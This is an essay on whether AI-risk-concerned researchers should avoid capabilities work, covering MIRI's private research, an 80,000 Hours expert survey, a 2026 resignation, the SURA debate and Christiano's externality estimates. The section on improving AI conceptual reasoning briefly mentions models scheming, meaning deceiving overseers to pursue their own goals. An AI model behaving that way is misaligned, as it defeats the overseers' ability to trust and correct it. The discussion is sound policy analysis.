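# Over-scrupulosity about advancing AI capabilities among safety-minded researchers

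## What the worry is and where it came from

Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also think they should do nothing to speed up its development. They turn down jobs in machine learning, keep research results to themselves, or stay away from AI altogether. People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk, have argued for years about whether this restraint protects anyone. Someone who avoids the field may slow AI down a little, but might have made AI safer by working in it.

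Critics use "over-scrupulosity" for caution about advancing AI that they think does more harm than good to safety. Scrupulosity is an old word for an exaggerated fear of doing wrong, so anyone who uses the term has already decided that the caution was a mistake. People who decline work that advances AI would mostly say that they had weighed the matter correctly. The neutral word is "withdrawal", which means staying out of AI work, or not publishing it, for fear of making dangerous AI arrive sooner.

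### Capabilities work and safety research

Capabilities work makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Safety research aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and much of it concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Some cases are easy to classify. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a large language model is doing capabilities work, and a researcher who checks whether the finished model deceives its users is doing safety research.

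A lot of research is harder to place. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, called the distinction between alignment and capabilities research "a fairly confused one", because alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. A single project can change both. For example, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make AI safer. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. But as the forum post *Alignment and capabilities* pointed out, debate also made image classification more accurate. Similarly, researchers put forward reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answer people prefer, as an alignment technique, and it also made language models much more useful as products. When safety research makes AI more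 capable as a side effect, this is usually called a capabilities externality.

Careers in safety and capabilities also overlap. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to help with large global problems, noted in *Anonymous advice* that many of the available ways to learn enough about AI to contribute to safety involve jobs that advance capabilities. In a separate review, it ranked jobs at leading AI companies among the best ways to gain AI-specific career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective, but warned that some of these jobs could do substantial harm. A student who wants to work on safety may therefore struggle to find a route that avoids capabilities work entirely.

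### Why speed looks dangerous

The worry starts from the claim that safety progress takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Handing the safety research over to AI systems would help, but the amount of time those systems get would still matter. Work that makes AI more capable sooner uses up some of this time, so each person who contributes to it adds risk, however slightly.

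A toy model makes the reasoning more exact. Let T be the number of years until somebody builds an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, and let S be the number of years until researchers know how to make such a system safe. Catastrophe follows if S is greater than T. If capabilities work brings the dangerous system forward by d years, catastrophe follows whenever S is greater than T − d. The added risk is the probability that safety researchers would have finished in time, but with less than d years to spare. If, for illustration, there is a 3% chance that they would have finished during the final year before T, spread evenly across that year, then speeding AI up by one week adds 3%/52, or about 0.06 percentage points of risk.

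Someone could accept all of this and still take the job. One person might move the date by much less than a week. The work might also shorten S, and a project that brings the safety solution forward by more than it brings the dangerous system forward reduces the risk. Alignment research that also advances capabilities could do this, and so, less directly, could a capabilities job that trains a future safety researcher. The model also leaves out everything else that depends on timelines, meaning how long it will take AI to reach a given level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level at which it matches or exceeds people at most tasks. For example, one expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted thought that shorter timelines would mean fewer groups building AGI at the critical moment, which would be good.

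### Three kinds of withdrawal

In October 2023 the pseudonymous LessWrong user 307th complained in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* that people concerned about AI risk were "becoming paralyzed" by the fear of speeding AI up. The complaint was about individual withdrawal, where the people who worry hold themselves back and everybody else carries on. 307th divided this into capabilities withdrawal, alignment withdrawal and general AI withdrawal. The complaint did not extend to laws restricting AI, which bind people whether or not they worry about the risk, or to agreements among companies to stop.

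Capabilities withdrawal means leaving, or never entering, work that makes AI more capable. 307th thought this had the widest support, and quoted a public request by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, to stop such work. A recent example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). According to CTV News' *They're playing with our lives*, Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

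Alignment withdrawal means not pursuing safety research, or not publishing it, in case it helps capabilities researchers. 307th's main example was MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its results private. Soares also encouraged researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, to keep their work closed where it could significantly advance capabilities. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that even safety researchers should not work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because methods for inspecting and aligning models help these companies turn the models into products.

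General AI withdrawal means avoiding anything else connected with AI. 307th cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who advised readers that building applications on language models was less bad than improving the models themselves, but still a concern, because successful applications attract more funding for capabilities work. At least one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum has described hesitating to pay for ChatGPT because the money would help fund OpenAI.

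Most of 307th's examples are of people urging withdrawal rather than practicing it. The post contains no count of jobs declined or papers withheld, so it is weak evidence of how far the paralysis had gone.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and 307th disagreed about what the mistake is supposed to be. Byrnes replied that people should weigh costs and benefits case by case. He gave the example of an idea that others will necessarily discover on the way to AGI. If it is correct, somebody else will eventually publish it, and a safety researcher can wait until then to discuss it openly. 307th answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes found this strange. If the speed-up is tiny and the benefit large, people will see that when they weigh the two honestly, but a person who refuses to weigh them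 will never notice the cases where the speed-up is large and the benefit tiny. 307th was objecting to more than bad estimates, and a reader could agree that many people overestimate their effect on timelines without agreeing that they should ignore it.

### MIRI's private research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment.

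In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Soares, then its executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This broke with normal practice in computer science, where researchers routinely post their papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent organization to stop publishing all of its findings openly.

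Fear of helping capabilities was only part of the reason. Soares also wanted MIRI's researchers to spend their time on research instead of on explaining half-formed ideas, and doubted that outsiders would get much out of those ideas yet. Soares explained the fear with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound for each number, so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It is useful but doesn't make computers any faster, and Soares thought that if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, can't recognize a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. An alignment insight of that type might open up new directions in capabilities research years later, and Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance what a given insight would lead to.

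Soares also gave a psychological reason for privacy. He wrote that many MIRI researchers would "flinch away from having insights" when they had not yet thought through the consequences for capabilities. Researchers reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that ideas would not be shared outside without a long approval process. So Soares expected privacy to speed up safety research on the whole, because people could have ideas first and decide whether to publish them later.

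This makes MIRI an awkward example for 307th. MIRI did withhold safety research because it might help capabilities, but it hoped that doing so would free its researchers from something very like the paralysis 307th complained about. 307th also attributed the policy partly to concern about short timelines, but Soares had written that the risk of helping capabilities mattered *less* if timelines were short, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities research.

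Soares expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful outside criticism. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

It is hard to tell from MIRI's results whether secrecy hurt its research. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017 and been most excited about. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but still called it the right bet. Neither account attributes these results to secrecy. The research was speculative and might well have failed in public too, and nobody ran an open version for comparison. The employee also thought that a critic in the same discussion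 had somewhat overstated how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding AI up.

Thomas Kwa's criticism is more direct. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, and made the remark 307th quoted, that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). It comes from *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a LessWrong dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). Soares, who mentored Kwa's team, withheld most of his detailed alignment ideas from the team because they were too close to capabilities insights. The fear was that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread from the team to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI. Before sharing anything, the team needed a long conversation about which of its ideas descended from which of Soares's, which discouraged them from sharing at all. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for the fear.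 When the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the project, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner had they talked earlier.

However, Kwa was describing one small team, not the 2018 policy as a whole. Kwa also blamed the team's lack of research experience, a shortage of concrete problems and difficulty communicating with Soares. Kwa thought full access to Soares's ideas would probably have improved the project's chances.

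### The 80,000 Hours survey

People choosing a job face a narrower question than MIRI's, which is whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. 80,000 Hours called this a hard question and asked 22 people to summarize their positions in writing. Its staff chose the people they thought were best informed, knowing that their views varied. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously and in full, with only minor edits.

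The two strictest replies come close to total refusal. One respondent's rule of thumb is not to advance capabilities, or to do it in private if it is unavoidable. The other tells readers to work only for companies that will neither push the frontier nor publish their methods, "or don't work", though even this leaves many jobs that use AI. Another respondent thought the considerations on both sides were of similar size and warned against confidence in any answer. Others were fairly relaxed. One thought that the skills a junior employee gains at an AI company probably outweigh the harm they do, and another that the effective altruism community worries too much about speeding up capabilities in general.

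80,000 Hours thought the replies reasonably represented the range of views among the wider group of experts. The replies can't show how common each view is, because the staff chose people partly for their differences and half of those people did not answer.

The replies also don't line up neatly from strict to permissive, because several respondents gave different advice for different kinds of work. One wrote "Students: don't sweat it", reasoning that the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering much. The same person told readers to avoid work on the main bottlenecks to AGI, even if it would be good for their careers, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or came with careful safeguards.

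## The case for refusing

In *Request*, Soares (2023) called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked everyone who does it to stop. 307th quoted this request as an example of capabilities withdrawal. It covers people who advance capabilities directly and as an end in itself. Soares exempted alignment researchers whose work makes AI more capable as a side effect they regret.

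Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities, and many people could claim an exemption on those grounds. Soares thinks most such projects still do more harm than good, because some alignment work can't be hurried.

### Work that can't be hurried

Some research goes much faster with more people, such as recording how a language model behaves in thousands of situations. Other research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on understanding the last one. Soares expects alignment to need a lot of this sequential work. He compares it to general relativity, which he thinks needed one researcher to spend years rebuilding the relevant concepts, and to fields that advanced only when a new generation found a better way to see the problem.

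He illustrates the point with a toy model. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Separate teams can divide up 900 of these and each finish its share in five years. The other 100 are four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time to finish. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, they run out of time, even if that project also completes all 900 of the divisible person-years. So a project can be a bad trade even if it yields two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress.

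Advanced AI might speed up the sequential work too. Expert 3, an anonymous respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, allowed for this. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has five years after AGI arrives before somebody destroys the world with it. If progress is steady, those five years cover half the problem. Researchers have to do the other half beforehand at the slower rate, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives after nine years instead, they will have solved only 95% of the problem when the five years end.

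This depends on how much advanced AI shortens the work. If it cut the 20 years to four, researchers could do all of the work after AGI arrived and would lose nothing if it came early. There is some evidence that AI can speed up deep theoretical work. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) described progress since 2024 as a step from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. But mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove since 1859, whereas Soares thinks alignment researchers still lack the right concepts for their problem. A system that is very good at answering precise questions might therefore help them less than the mathematical results suggest.

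Expert 3 thought advancing capabilities was clearly justified in one case, when the advance is a necessary result of progress on the most sequential parts of alignment and is kept private. But few people can tell which parts those are, so Expert 3 still recommended a rule of almost always refusing.

### How one person could matter

If the argument from serial time is right, each lost month does more harm, but someone who brings AGI forward by an hour still takes away only an hour. Two other respondents gave reasons to think individuals can have larger effects.

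Expert 9 argued that talent in AI is concentrated, so the choices of very able people matter a lot. If such a person turns down a capabilities job to do alignment research, capabilities progress slows and alignment progress speeds up. The same argument is reassuring for most other people, because if a few researchers account for much of the progress, the rest account for little of it.

Expert 5 was more concerned with what researchers make public. Publishing a method, releasing a model or showing off an exciting result can draw new people into the field and convince investors that AI companies will be very profitable. Someone of ordinary ability can do this damage, because other people do most of the work that follows. Expert 5 therefore suggested getting a clear statement from an employer that its research will always be closed. Expert 3 trusted such promises less. Teams that say they will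 go private when it matters tend to publish enough beforehand to give their insights away, sometimes arguing that they couldn't hire the best people otherwise.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a LessWrong post, argues that small advances are also more dangerous than they look because progress compounds. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow from the exponential growth the post assumes. Suppose capabilities grow as C(t) = C₀e^(kt), and a discovery multiplies them by 1 + ε. The discovery makes them reach any given later level ln(1 + ε)/k years sooner, whether it comes early or late. This is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, so a discovery worth a week of the field's work brings AGI one week closer. It could bring AGI closer still if it also attracted investment that would never have come otherwise, which was Expert 5's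 worry about hype.

### Refusing even if the effect is tiny

Other arguments for refusal don't need one person's work to move AGI by any noticeable amount.

One argument for refusing is that it sets a norm. Expert 3 thought it would be good for the field's culture if all conscientious people refused capabilities work until alignment was in better shape, and that each of them who accepts such work undermines this. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* similarly argues that if every alignment researcher excused such work on the grounds that somebody else would soon do it anyway, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

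The argument concerns the effect of a policy that many people follow. It still depends on the group being large enough to matter and on each person's choice influencing some of the others. A person who refuses quietly, in a field where most researchers don't share the worry, does little to establish a norm.

Another argument is that some acts are wrong whatever difference they make. Philosophers call this objection deontological, and Expert 5 used the word when condemning people who publish capabilities advances. Someone who refuses to drive a getaway car doesn't have to show that the robbery will fail without a driver. Similarly, someone can refuse to help build a machine that might kill everyone without showing that refusing will delay it, even if a less careful engineer will take the job.

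A rule like this has to specify what counts as helping. Writing the code that trains a frontier model counts, but it is much less clear whether paying for a chatbot does. Soares's request depends on people's purposes, which permits alignment research but also makes it easier to rationalize other work. Soares accepted that some people who simply enjoy capabilities research would persuade themselves that it was relevant to alignment.

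*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues for a high standard of evidence for capabilities work, but not a ban. It compares this to how most people treat stealing: they think it is sometimes justified, but want very good evidence before they accept that a particular theft was. The post gives two reasons for this standard. Money and prestige reward people for finding arguments in favor of capabilities work, and any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group decides for everybody. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that many alignment researchers feel incentives in the opposite direction, such as discomfort at contributing to the danger and social pressure to work on safety. If the commenter is right, a higher standard of proof would reinforce these researchers' existing bias against capabilities work.

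### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The case for refusing reached a far larger audience on September 8, 2026, when Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He thought that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path.

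Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, but he did not tell them to resign. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. Coxon had been there for only four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

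According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. This is good evidence that a resignation can attract attention, but weaker evidence that resignations change policy, because Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had kept racing after earlier safety-related departures.

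Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger agreed that the danger was serious and that the companies weren't ready for it, but Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed, so a person's estimate of the risk doesn't settle whether they will refuse.

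### The dispute over SURA

That autumn Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who do alignment research, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to race on.

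Alexander favors a pause. His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on one, and his second is for the companies most concerned about alignment to pause together. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that a large share of the good outcomes come from what he calls Plan C, which covers the cases where it doesn't. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the careful companies first widen their lead over the careless ones. They pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, use their lead to make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before the others catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they won't have a lead to use for this safety work.

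Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander for much the same reason, arguing that safety measures take resources that companies can spare only if they are ahead. Decker also saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and so had less reason than most people in this dispute to want an immediate stop. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promised that the views in it were independent.

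Alexander argued that SURA makes sense only if some combination of four assumptions holds: alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, racing is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz thought there could be good reasons for SURA even if all four were false. He conceded that Plan C might account for many of the good outcomes, and called this Alexander's best point. But he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even under Plan C, though he said this was uncertain.

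Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a safety method, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the case for unilateral pauses. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a frontier company stops its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments as well. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everybody else. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause too. The company would risk some of its lead, but it wouldn't have to give up the race for good.

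Irving argued that it is no easier to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and companies tend not to do that.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. Plan C does badly on this test because any company or country that believes it is the responsible one can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, they all speed up.

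Alexander replied that people who try and fail to strike a bargain are not then obliged to make the better side surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as writing that he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, although he thinks war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offered a different comparison, in which Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first so that they can arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

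A careful company's victory might endanger the whole world if the company reached superintelligence without having solved alignment, whereas a Ukrainian victory would not. People who give Plan C a decent chance will therefore find Alexander's comparison more natural, and people who think it almost hopeless will prefer Pace's. But Pace's citizens are also taking power that nobody gave them, which would be objectionable even if their plan worked. Coxon had a similar complaint about private companies.

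### From companies to individual jobs

Alexander's argument about the lead applies much better to a company than to one of its engineers. Rivals would overtake Anthropic if it stopped, but it would carry on without one engineer, perhaps very slightly more slowly. However, an engineer who barely affects the company's lead probably barely affects the date of AGI either, so leaving also does less good.

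Plan C also depends on having people inside the leading companies who care about alignment, and this requirement matters more for individual decisions. If all of them quit, those who remain will be less likely to pause at the critical moment. This argument is strongest for alignment researchers and senior staff. Soares doesn't ask alignment researchers to stop, so someone could accept his request in full and still agree with Alexander that these researchers should stay.

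Only a company can carry out Irving's pause. The closest an employee can come is to refuse capabilities work without leaving the company, by asking to transfer to alignment or product work.

The moral arguments carry over more directly because they are about what a person may take part in. Buterin describes SURA entirely in terms of individuals. Someone who works at a frontier AI company and believes it is being reckless should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Pace's last comparison is also about a single employee, whose safety company has decided to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than the competition.

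Raising awareness is mostly open to people who already have the job. Coxon could describe what researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic said in private, and he gave up equity to do so. A student who turns down an offer from the same companies has no such story, and few people will hear about the refusal. If awareness were all that mattered, the student might do better to take the job and resign later, but that would mean doing capabilities work in the meantime.

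## How much one person's work speeds up AI

The harm that student would do depends on how much one more person speeds up AI progress. Nobody has measured this directly. The most useful public guesses come from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. In early 2023 he argued about them on LessWrong with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

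Christiano guessed that 10% more people doing capabilities work would speed up AI progress by about 3%. The gain is smaller than 10% because each researcher adds less as the field grows, and because progress also depends on computing power, which extra researchers don't supply. If safety researchers made up 10% of the field and none of them worried about advancing capabilities as a side effect, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%, since that isn't their goal. He called this a rough a priori argument and told readers to look at the facts of each case.

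Expert 8, another respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, was similarly relaxed and thought the incentives for capabilities work far outweigh any boost from people who follow the organization's advice.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 people do capabilities work, 1,000 people do safety research, and AGI is three years away. One more capabilities researcher adds 0.01% to the workforce and, on Christiano's ratio, 0.003% to the speed of progress. Over three years this brings AGI forward by about 47 minutes. If the same ratio holds for safety, one more safety researcher speeds up safety research by 0.03%, which adds almost eight hours of progress over the same period.

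To compare the two, Christiano proposed judging work by how much it advances safety minus X times how much it accelerates timelines. X is the number of hours of safety progress needed to make up for bringing AGI one hour closer. In the toy model of S and T, X is 1, because all that matters is whether safety researchers finish first. Christiano thought 10 was a reasonable conservative figure for 2023. If AGI arrives a month early, safety researchers lose a month, but so does everyone else whose preparations would have reduced the risk.

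Suppose someone can get into safety research only by first spending an equal amount of time on capabilities. They gain about ten hours of safety progress for every hour of acceleration, so the trade is worth making if X is below 10 and harmful if X is above 10. Christiano's guess for X is 10, which would make the benefit and harm equal. But if the person could have started in an equally good safety job, that would have been better, whatever X is.

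With the toy model's 3% of risk per year, 47 minutes adds about 2.7 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is an expected loss of more than 20,000 lives. So a capabilities job needs a better defense than its small effect, such as the larger amount of safety work it makes possible.

The figure also assumes that the company hires an additional person. If the company would have hired someone else for the same position, the marginal effect is only the difference between how much the two candidates would speed up AI in that job, plus the effect of whatever the rejected candidate does instead.

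The 47-minute figure is an average, so it doesn't show the concentration of talent that Expert 9 described. If 1% of the 10,000 people account for half of the effect, each of those 100 people brings AGI forward by about 39 hours, and each of the others by about 24 minutes. If only 300 people at frontier AI companies drive progress, one more of them would bring AGI forward by about 26 hours. Most people can't tell in advance whether they will make a breakthrough, but they can usually tell whether a job is at the frontier.

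### When safety research helps capabilities

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* drew a reply from Christiano, who thought that a useful version of its argument would need numbers. He offered a formula for the harm that safety research does through its capabilities externalities, as a fraction of the good it does:

harm / benefit = A × B × C

A is the fraction of AI researchers who work on existential safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, so it plays the same role as X. Christiano guessed that A was between 1% and 10%, B was about 10% and C was about 10, which puts the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. He thought the true figure was nearer 1%, partly because research accounts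 for less than 30% of what shortens timelines, and the rest comes from things like better chips and experience with products.

B accounts for most of the disagreement. Christiano thought many people in the safety community would put it at 100%, and at 1,000% for good alignment work. If A is 10%, a B of 100% makes the harm equal to the benefit, and a B of 1,000% makes the harm ten times the benefit. The worked example broke even because someone who does capabilities work directly has a B of 100% by definition.

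One reason to expect a low B, given by Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey, is that a single project that isn't trying to advance capabilities probably does little to advance them compared with the many projects that are. This reasoning is weaker for work on what Expert 6 calls AGI bottlenecks, such as making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, because even a side effect could matter there.

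Christiano also suspected that many people who call a safety project net negative really believe it does nothing for safety. In that case, they should object to the project even if it has no effect on capabilities.

Christiano had pointed out that unreliable models are hard to sell, so research that makes them more robust or honest makes AI products more valuable. Hendrycks wanted a narrower definition of capabilities. He counted only "general capabilities", the skills that help a system with a very wide range of tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. In computer vision, the main measure was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, because it correlates with performance on many other tasks. Training a model to resist images altered to fool it lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so Hendrycks treated this as safety research. If it ever became the best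 way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he thought, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should move on.

Under the same test, truthfulness splits into three goals. Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world, calibration means reporting them with the right amount of confidence, and honesty means reporting what the model believes. Hendrycks considered only accuracy a capability.

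He accepted that companies deploy a system sooner if it seems safe, which could bring the danger closer, but he thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. Anyone who tried to avoid it completely would also have to stop talking about AI risk, since that draws attention to AI.

Hendrycks has argued that researchers can easily avoid capabilities externalities in over a dozen lines of safety research. Christiano thought avoiding them would hold safety research back. He expected safety researchers to lose at least two to four times as much by ruling out 30% of their possible topics as by cutting all their work by 30%, because more people would crowd into the remaining topics. He also preferred a project with ten units of safety and one of capabilities to a project with one unit of safety and none of capabilities. The first project is better as long as a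 unit of capabilities does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, but a strict rule against capabilities externalities would forbid it.

### The disputed cases

ChatGPT is the best-known possible example of safety work greatly speeding up AI. An alignment team at OpenAI had used human feedback to build InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Hendrycks said ChatGPT arrived far earlier because of this work, and that its early arrival made Google more competitive in AI and sent many billions of dollars into efforts to build AGI.

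Christiano blamed the hype more on OpenAI's free public release of ChatGPT than on the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research almost without publicity, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. So the same technique could exist without setting off a race, at least for a while. But Anthropic's restraint didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and a researcher who develops a technique can't control what every company does with it. Christiano was also judging his own work, since he had helped develop the technique.

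In a smaller case, the group ARC Evals tested whether models could act autonomously. Its findings appeared in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 and may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. One commenter who raised this example guessed that it made at most a few weeks' difference, because many other developers were building similar tools.

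Interpretability is the most doubtful case. Hendrycks could not name a time when it had made a state-of-the-art model more accurate. Another commenter pointed to H3, a language-model architecture from December 2022. Its designers used small test tasks to find what their models lacked, and one of these tasks came from interpretability researchers' work on how transformers, the standard type of language model, copy earlier patterns in a text. Interpretability did influence H3, but H3 itself did not replace the transformer, so the example does not contradict Hendrycks's claim about leading models.

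Christiano thought that if safety-minded people had sped AI up, they had done so almost entirely by persuading the field to spend more on scale. AI researchers consistently put too much weight on clever ideas and too little on building larger models, and OpenAI corrected this sooner than others would have when it trained GPT-3. Some of the people involved cared about safety, but they built GPT-3 deliberately, expecting a big capabilities advance. GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of safety research, but it does show how much a few people can matter when they control a large budget and the rest of the field is neglecting something.

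Critics of Christiano's estimates would also count the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. One argued that because safety-minded people helped create these companies, they did a very significant fraction of the past decade's capabilities work, which would make the historical B much larger than 10%. Defenders of the safety community reply that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including the public attention that AI risk now gets. They also think the harms are smaller today. When few researchers took AGI seriously, convincing one more could change the direction of the field, but now there is enormous investment in AI from people who never cared about safety.

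### Whether the 2023 numbers still hold

Christiano was describing a field in which people did the research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes this passage but tells readers to ignore the companies' statements about risk, because the companies have kept releasing stronger models. Those releases are a reason to doubt the companies' promises to slow down, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's account of what is driving progress.

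If Amodei is right, an ordinary engineer probably saves less time than the worked example suggests. One more person is a smaller share of the total research effort when AI does much of the work. A discovery that saved the field a week of work in 2023 might save only a day now. And if AGI is one year away instead of three, 0.003% of the remaining time is 16 minutes.

The people who direct the AI systems may matter more than before, though. If a few hundred researchers decide what thousands of AI agents work on, one researcher's good decision quickly has large effects. The example with 300 researchers therefore fits these people better than the one with 10,000.

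Each minute lost probably also does more harm than it used to. Christiano expected C to rise as the rest of the world began adapting to AI. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to the catastrophe, when researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves. If years near the catastrophe are twice as valuable as years now, losing a year now and gaining half a year later cancel out. By the same reasoning, losing time near the catastrophe is especially bad. If X has risen from 10 to 30 since 2023, the person in the worked example who did capabilities work to get into safety now does three times as much harm as good.

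### Making AI better at philosophy

In 2026 the debate about externalities turned to a proposal to advance some capabilities on purpose. Its supporters want AI to improve at conceptual reasoning, the philosophy-like thinking people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. They expect companies to neglect this skill because it's hard to grade and less profitable than programming. They also expect companies to hand much of their alignment research to AI when time is short. A model that was unusually good at conceptual reasoning for its size could do this research while being less capable in other ways, which would make it less able to scheme (deceive its overseers in pursuit of its own goals).

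The main objection is that AI is bad at alignment research for many of the same reasons it is bad at capabilities research. It has poor judgment about messy questions and is unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. A critic of the proposal cited the example of telling a model to think step by step. This looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it worked on many kinds of problems and helped inspire today's reasoning models.

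One defender replied that companies already push general skills and AI research so hard that an outsider can add very little. The defender had also heard from capabilities researchers that small amounts of training on one type of task usually don't improve a model much at others. But new training techniques tend to spread, so the defender suggested safer contributions, such as recording philosophers' discussions for models to learn from.

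The critic thought this defense was inconsistent. If conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and overlaps with other capabilities, supporters can't also claim that nobody outside the companies can advance those capabilities because all the easy gains are gone.

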